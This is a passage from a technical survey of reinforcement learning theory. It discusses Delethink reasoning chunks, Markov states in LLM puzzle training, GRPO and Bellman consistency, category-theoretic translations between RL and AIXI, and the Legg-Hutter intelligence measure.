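Using all the text so far as the state also takes a lot of computation. Standard language models compare each new token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of an answer roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Aghajohari and colleagues limit the state with a method called Delethink. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens, then the environment deletes everything except the question, a short opening passage and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues from what remains. It has to learn to write down, before the deletion, whatever it will need afterwards.

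With five such chunks, a model of 1.5 billion parameters could reason for 24,000 tokens, and it matched or exceeded the accuracy of a model trained with the full text as its state. It continued to improve when allowed up to 128,000 tokens in testing, while the other model levelled off. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 processor instead of 27. At 24,000 tokens, each training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5, a modest saving.

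Deleting the model's reasoning does less harm than hiding the sign in the corridor, because the model still has the question and can redo any lost work, while the agent in the corridor can't recover the sign. (The shortened text isn't strictly a Markov state, because it doesn't record how many chunks are left.) Redoing work can still take a lot of computation. Aghajohari and colleagues tested larger models on crosswords, where deletion can remove words already found, and saw the limits of using the method without further training. When a model uses tools, deleting a web page could remove information that the model can't work out again.

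*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) replaces the history with a description of the current situation. Yuan and Xie used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle, varying only what the model was given before each move. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle.

| Input before each move | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
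|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and all moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| All boards and all moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

All three inputs are Markov states, because the starting board and the moves determine the current board. The differences therefore come from how easily the model can use the information. Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason in words before moving, because models that reason this way often reconstruct the current board. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it probably exaggerates the disadvantage of giving a history to models that can reason.

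In their theory, merging the histories that lead to the same position can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. If a learned model supplies the position, its errors add a loss of up to $2H^3\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of moves and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error per move. With ten moves and one error in 1,000, the added loss is at most 2 out of a maximum reward of 10.

### Necessary conditions and sufficient ones

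GRPO shows that Bellman consistency isn't necessary for what the field calls reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the dominant way to turn a pretrained language model into a reasoner, and says the standard recipe replaces the value network with a group baseline. Where developers keep a critic, it mainly helps the model learn more from each attempt. SAO and the method of Qi and colleagues both train the critic on final scores.

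Current practice provides limited evidence about the Markov assumption. When a model answers a single question from the full text, the assumption always holds, so success doesn't show whether learning depends on it. Agents with trimmed inputs are a better test. Training can improve them without proof that their input is a Markov state, but the improvement doesn't show how much more reward they would have earned with the missing information.

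Testing whether the two conditions are sufficient for good behaviour would require agents known to meet both, and a way to measure how far they fall short of the best possible policy. Language models provide neither, because nobody can compute the true values of partial answers at this scale, and benchmarks only compare finished models with each other, a practice that Bowling and Elelimy criticise. Much of the models' skill also comes from pretraining. In Samineni and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3-8B solved 65% of GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning and 92% after it.

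Failures are just as hard to interpret. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed with VAPO, an earlier method with a learned value function (a critic), and with standard GRPO, which has no critic. Nobody knew whether VAPO's values were close to Bellman-consistent, so its collapse doesn't show that Bellman consistency is insufficient.

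## Comparing architectures: what a common framework can hold

A tabular Q-learner, a language model trained with GRPO, and AIXI store different things and learn by different rules. Comparing them requires a description general enough to cover all three and specific enough to tell them apart. De los Riscos and colleagues look for such a description by studying how one architecture translates into another.

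### How translations work

Their framework uses three terms from category theory. A category is a collection of objects and arrows between them, where following one arrow and then another is equivalent to following a single arrow. These arrows are called morphisms. A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another and preserves how the arrows compose.

Inside an architecture, the objects are types, such as states or parameters, and the morphisms are components, such as the policy. On a larger scale, the objects are whole architectures and the morphisms are translations between them.

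A translation from architecture $A$ to architecture $B$ must cover all three layers. One functor maps the wiring of $A$ to the wiring of $B$, and another does the same for knowledge. Where $A$ connects a piece of wiring to a piece of knowledge, $B$ must connect their translations. Each constraint in $A$ also needs a counterpart about the corresponding part of $B$, but $B$ doesn't have to impose it, so a strict architecture can be translated into a lax one.

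Translations carry agents backwards. Suppose $A$ requires a policy, while $B$ has one component that predicts and another that chooses. The translation $F$ sends the policy to these two components in sequence. An agent of $B$ has working versions of both, so it can supply the policy that $A$ requires. In general, the agent implements a part $X$ of $A$ by

$$I_A(X) = I_B(F(X)),$$

where $I_B$ is its implementation of the parts of $B$.

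An agent obtained in this way has all the parts $A$ requires but may violate $A$'s constraints. De los Riscos and colleagues call a translation admissibility-preserving if it turns every valid agent of $B$ into a valid agent of $A$.

### Attempting a translation from reinforcement learning to AIXI

The paper gives no translation between reinforcement learning and AIXI, so we attempt one below, using the paper's lists of their parts. A translation from one architecture to another converts agents in the opposite direction, so a translation from reinforcement learning to AIXI would let us read AIXI as a reinforcement learner.

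The reinforcement learning architecture has a state $S$, an action $A$, an experience $E$ and a store $\Theta$. AIXI's wiring has actions, observations $O$, rewards $R$, a history $H$ and a predictive kernel $K$, with these components:

$$\text{InitEnvKernel}: H \to K, \qquad \text{Policy}: H \times K \to A,$$

$$\text{EnvInteraction}: H \times A \to O \times R, \qquad \text{UpdateHistory}: H \times A \times O \times R \to H.$$

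Actions clearly translate to actions. The state has to become the history, because AIXI's interaction with the environment takes the history as input. It is less clear what the store should translate to.

If we treat the store as the kernel, the two policies match exactly, since one takes a state and a store and the other takes a history and a kernel. The update doesn't match, because it should combine the old kernel with a new experience to produce a new kernel, but AIXI's only component that produces a kernel starts from the history. We can get around this by letting each experience include the whole history. The translated update then discards the old kernel, adds the latest percept to the history and builds a new kernel from the result. The inputs and outputs now fit, but the store no longer carries anything from one step to the next.

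The kernel satisfies the value constraint if we count whatever an agent can work out from what it stores, although the kernel itself isn't a value function.

Bellman consistency is harder to fit into a common framework. Experience changes the entries in a Q-learner's table, whereas AIXI's prior fixes the values of all possible histories before the first action, and experience only determines which of these values the agent uses next. If the Bellman operator is defined on the mixture environment, AIXI's values satisfy the Bellman equation from the start, by the recursive definition of value, so no convergence is needed. If the operator is defined on the true environment, as in the paper's Q-learning example, AIXI may never reach the solution. For instance, the Bayesian agent that avoids the irreversible action will always value it at 0.4, even if its true value is 1.

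If the store is the history, the update now fits well, because AIXI adds each new action and percept to its history. The policy also works if it first builds a kernel from the history and then uses it to choose an action. But the translation fails for the experience type, which reinforcement learning connects to a piece of knowledge. In AIXI, only the history and the kernel have such connections, and new observations and rewards do not.

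The value constraint fails too, because a history alone doesn't determine values. In the example with two pulls of a slot machine, both agents had seen the same win, but one expected 2/3 from the next pull and the other expected 0.5. To calculate AIXI's values, we would need to know its universal machine as well as its history.

Mapping the store to both the history and the kernel fixes the update and the value constraint. The connection to knowledge is still missing, though adding an experience type to AIXI's knowledge layer would be a small change. Bellman consistency poses the same difficulty as in the first attempt, so the translation still does not preserve admissibility if the operator refers to the true environment. The Markov property causes no difficulty in any version, because the history is always a Markov state.

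A translation in the opposite direction would treat reinforcement learners as versions of AIXI. A Q-learner would then have to meet AIXI's five restrictions, but it has neither a class of hypotheses nor a prior.

### Theorems that still need proofs

An appendix to the paper states 17 theorems about architectures without proof. De los Riscos and colleagues list proving them as a main short-term goal. Some are safe to accept, such as the "Architectural Yoneda Principle", a standard lemma that holds in every category. The theorems specific to agents are better read as conjectures.

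The first theorem can't be right as stated. Its main assumption is that $B$ imposes the translated version of every constraint in $A$, and it concludes that every valid agent of $A$ gives a valid agent of $B$. But if $B$ is a copy of $A$ with one extra constraint that no agent can meet, the assumption holds and $B$ has no valid agents, even if $A$ has some. The assumption fits the backward direction better, from valid agents of $B$ to valid agents of $A$, which the main text and a later theorem in the appendix use.

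Two other theorems concern causal reinforcement learning, which has a second store for a causal model and a component that simulates interventions on that model. According to the appendix, this architecture strictly includes reinforcement learning. For the wiring, such an inclusion is easy to construct by mapping the single store to the pair of stores and the single update to the two updates together.

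By the backward rule, however, this inclusion turns causal learners into reinforcement learners. This is plausible, because a causal learner with consistent values is a reinforcement learner whose store has some internal structure. The inclusion does not turn an ordinary Q-learner into a causal learner, because the Q-learner has no causal model. The causal architecture can express more, but fewer agents qualify for it. The companion theorem recovers reinforcement learning by removing the causal structure, but it assumes most of what needs proving, namely that a suitable translation exists. Readers cannot fully check either theorem yet, because the paper states the causal constraints only in prose.

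According to the theorem, AIXI does not split into a product $A_1 \otimes A_2$ of two modules with separate knowledge, constraints and agents. The paper doesn't define this product for architectures, and the theorem's assumption that AIXI chooses actions through a "globally coupled" computation is close to its conclusion.

The claim is still plausible for modules that work side by side. AIXI's universal class includes hypotheses in which a move in one game affects another, so if it plays two unrelated games at once, it can't treat them separately from the start. But the theorem wouldn't exclude modules that work one after the other. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, has a predictor and a planner, and its designers could have replaced either without redesigning the other.

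A short calculation reveals a more basic problem. For every type, the framework's wiring language includes an operation that copies one value into two and an operation that merges two values into one. Among its laws is this one: merging $x$ with $y$ and then copying the result must be the same as copying $y$ and then merging $x$ with the first copy. Suppose these operations are ordinary functions, as in the paper's tabular Q-learner. The other laws make copying turn $y$ into $(y,y)$. If $m$ is the result of merging $x$ and $y$, we get

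$$(m, m) = (m, y),$$

so $m = y$. The mirror image of the law gives $m = x$. Any two values of a type are therefore equal, and a Q-table that has only one possible content cannot learn.

Taken literally, the definition of an agent excludes the paper's own example, and replacing functions with probabilities doesn't fix this. A language with only copying and discarding would avoid the problem, but de los Riscos and colleagues chose a richer one, partly to represent feedback loops. The informal comparison of parts and constraints doesn't depend on the choice of language.

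### Five agents and nine constraints

We can also compare agents without translations, by checking each against both lists of constraints. The first four rows below are the constraints on reinforcement learning, and the other five are the restrictions on AIXI. The entries are our own judgements, based on the theorems and experiments described so far.

| Constraint | Tabular Q-learner | GRPO-trained model | Bayes-adaptive agent | AIXI | AIQI |
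|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores values | Yes | No | Indirectly, through beliefs | Indirectly, through its kernel | Yes, as predicted returns |
| Bellman consistency | In the limit, with enough exploration | No values to test | Yes, for its mixture | Yes, for its mixture, if values are recursive | Approximately, in the limit |
| Policy uses values | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from random exploration |
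| Markov property | Depends on the chosen state | Yes, if the input keeps all the text | Yes, for its mixture, with beliefs in the state | Yes, with the history as state | Yes, with the history as state |
| Universal class of environments | No | No | No | Yes | No, it has return predictors |
| Simplicity prior | No | No | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| Posterior updating | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from returns |
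| Bayesian mixture | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, of return predictors |
| Planning by expected reward | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The Bayes-adaptive agent and AIQI meet constraints from both lists. The GRPO-trained model meets only the Markov property, which describes its input more than how it learns.

The table leaves out some things that strongly affect behaviour. AIXI with a dogmatic prior would have the same column as AIXI with an ordinary one, even though the dogmatic prior can make it do worse than random guessing. The table also doesn't show how much an agent explores, apart from the condition on Q-learning and AIQI's random choices.

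### Histories as a common language

Kim and Lee work in general reinforcement learning, which describes agents and environments only in terms of histories. All five agents fit this framework. Even the tabular Q-learner is a policy over histories, because its history, starting table and learning rates determine its current table. For the GRPO-trained model, we have to decide whether the agent is the finished model or the whole training process.

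Some theorems then cover very different agents at once. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem on deterministic policies, for instance, applies both to AIXI and to a greedy Q-learner with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Kim and Lee note that the theorem rules out even strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. The disadvantage is that the description contains only what an agent does after each history, so it doesn't distinguish a table of values from a set of hypotheses if both lead to the same actions.

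Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, ask what a decision problem must look like to have a Bellman equation at all. They find three conditions that are jointly sufficient:

1. The probabilities of what happens next depend on the history only through a summary that the agent can update step by step.
2. The total return combines one-step contributions, each of which depends on the history only through such a summary.
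3. The method for turning uncertain returns into a single number gives the same result in stages as it does all at once, and it handles a reward already received separately from the uncertain rest.

With ordinary probabilities, some summary always meets the first condition, though it may have to be a belief or the whole history. The first two conditions separate two requirements that a Markov state meets together. The robot that should keep to the same side in both hallways may need only its position to predict where it goes next, but its return also depends on which side it used before.

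The third condition holds for expected returns but not for every sensible attitude to risk. Suppose an agent judges a gamble by the average of its worst half. A fair coin gives it 10 on tails, and heads leads to a second fair coin that gives it 0 or 10. The chance of 0 is one quarter, so the worst half of the whole gamble averages 5. If the agent works in stages, it values heads at 0 and tails at 10, and the worst half of those two is 0. The stage values therefore don't combine into the value of the whole gamble. As Rosas and colleagues show, changing the probabilities can restore a Bellman equation in such cases, but the right change depends on the returns.

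The decision problems of all five agents fit this framework, since each involves an expected sum of rewards. But it describes problems and their values and leaves out how an agent learns, so it can't show the difference between a Q-learner and GRPO on the same task.

### Learning algorithms as two-way processes

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, describe the algorithms themselves. Their basic unit, called an optic, is a process with a forward and a backward pass. In a Q-learner, the forward pass turns the table into a policy. After the agent acts, the backward pass uses what happened to calculate a target for one entry of the table.

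Small changes to this diagram give other algorithms. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, uses the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the next action the agent actually takes. Its diagram contains the agent's policy twice, whereas Q-learning's contains it once, along with a second policy that always takes the best action and is used only in the calculation. A Monte Carlo method uses only rewards in its target, with no connection back to the table. AIQI's targets also have this form, but the paper's examples don't cover its use of whole histories.

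The framework also includes dynamic programming, actor-critic methods and deep Q-learning. It doesn't require the stored parameters to be values, so GRPO should also fit, as an actor without a critic. The argument about whether GRPO only solves a contextual bandit is simple to state in this framework, because a bandit's diagram has no link from an action to the agent's next situation.

This generality comes with limitations. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto assume that the environment is an MDP and define Bellman operators by example instead of in general. They also set convergence aside, so a Q-learner that diverges has the same diagram as one that converges. Their construction represents the step that evaluates a policy as an optic, but it can't represent the step that picks the best action that way.

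In an earlier paper in this line of work, *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022), Q-learning made no essential use of optics, and continuous time was a serious obstacle because composing two optics means taking one step after another. The 2024 paper addresses the Q-learning problem by having the operator produce a change to the table instead of a whole new table. The framework could include AIXI and the Bayes-adaptive agent by using a history or a belief as the state, but the 2024 paper doesn't show how their hypotheses would fit.

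### Coalgebras

Mahadevan (2025), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras*, begins by modeling the systems that agents act in as coalgebras. A coalgebra is a set of states with a rule for what can follow each state, and a functor specifies the form of that rule. For a Markov chain, the rule gives a probability distribution over next states. Other functors add actions or sets of alternatives. Coalgebras include MDPs, POMDPs, and predictive state representations, which describe a state by predictions about future observations.

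Mahadevan then treats each method for solving MDPs as a functor from a category of MDPs to a category of value functions. Finding the fixed point of a Bellman operator is then a case of finding a final coalgebra, a system into which every other system of the same form maps in exactly one way. The paper is a draft in which Mahadevan deliberately puts intuition ahead of rigour.

The environments of all five agents could fit in the framework, with histories as states where necessary. The main learning algorithms in the paper are Q-learning and other temporal-difference methods. A prior over hypotheses would have to go into the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. GRPO has no value function for the functor to produce.

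In the paper's main examples, the arrows are homomorphisms, which preserve transitions and rewards. Hutter's example summarizes four observations as two states and preserves only the values, so no homomorphism maps the observations to the states. Q-learning still finds the right values with this summary. Mahadevan allows other arrows, so this is a limit of the examples and not necessarily of the framework.

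### When a machine counts as an agent

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) starts with a machine that has inputs, an internal state and outputs that depend on that state. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief about some hidden state of the world. It is consistent if, after every input, the belief assigned to the machine's new internal state is the one Bayes' rule requires. If the outputs are also optimal for those beliefs and some reward, the machine counts as solving a POMDP.

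Suppose a machine controls the can-collecting robot and stores a number that we interpret as its belief that the battery is fresh. After one search that leaves the battery high, the number is 0.64. If the next search runs the battery down, the number must change to 0.26 for this interpretation to hold.

The hidden state and the reward are part of the interpretation and don't have to exist in the machine's surroundings, so a machine can have consistent beliefs that are completely wrong. This lets us distinguish coherent reasoning from correct reasoning, which a constraint about the true environment doesn't allow.

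Bayes-adaptive agents with finitely many hypotheses fit this definition well. AIXI doesn't, because its hypothesis class is infinite and Biehl and Virgo allow only distributions with finitely many outcomes, a restriction they make to avoid technicalities. The definition also excludes approximate inference, which is a more serious limitation. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents, but small errors in their beliefs would disqualify them.

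The definition also seems to admit too much. If an interpretation has only one possible hidden state and assigns zero reward to everything, the machine's beliefs never need to change and every action is optimal. A thermostat, a Q-learner and a GRPO-trained model all solve a POMDP under this interpretation. Showing that a machine has an interesting interpretation is therefore more informative than showing that it has one at all.

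A follow-up to this line of research, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's external behaviour. But different beliefs and rewards can produce the same behaviour, as a transformation in the paper by Rosas and colleagues shows. Suppose an agent chooses a guaranteed return of 0.5 over a 40% chance of 1. It would make the same choice if the guaranteed return were 1/3 and it believed the alternative offered a 57% chance of 0.5. More generally, the ranking of actions stays the same if we multiply the probability of each return $u$ by $1+u$, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and replace each return with $u/(1+u)$.

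### Comparing agents by score

The measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 uses only behaviour. It gives a policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the policy's expected return from the start in the computable environment $\nu$, and $K(\nu)$ is that environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Any policy over histories has a score, so all five agents fit, and nobody has to decide what counts as a value or a hypothesis.

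The score is the policy's value in a mixture of environments weighted by simplicity, as in AIXI. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score if it uses the same weights, so the ranking is informative mainly about other agents.

The weights depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. Suppose one environment gives a return of 1 to a policy that always goes left and 0 to a policy that always goes right, and a second environment does the reverse. On one machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 3 and 10 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. If the policies do equally well everywhere else, the left-going policy's weighted total return is higher by about 0.124. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the right-going policy's is higher by the same amount.

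Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so program lengths differ between them by at most a constant. But here a seven-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 128, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Leike and Hutter's result about measuring AIXI with a different universal prior is the extreme case.

The measure is also uncomputable, and a single number doesn't show in which environments an agent succeeds. A Q-learner could get a low score because its state omits a cue, because it explores too little, or because the environments that suit it have long programs. We would have to look at its state, its exploration and its results in particular environments to distinguish these explanations.
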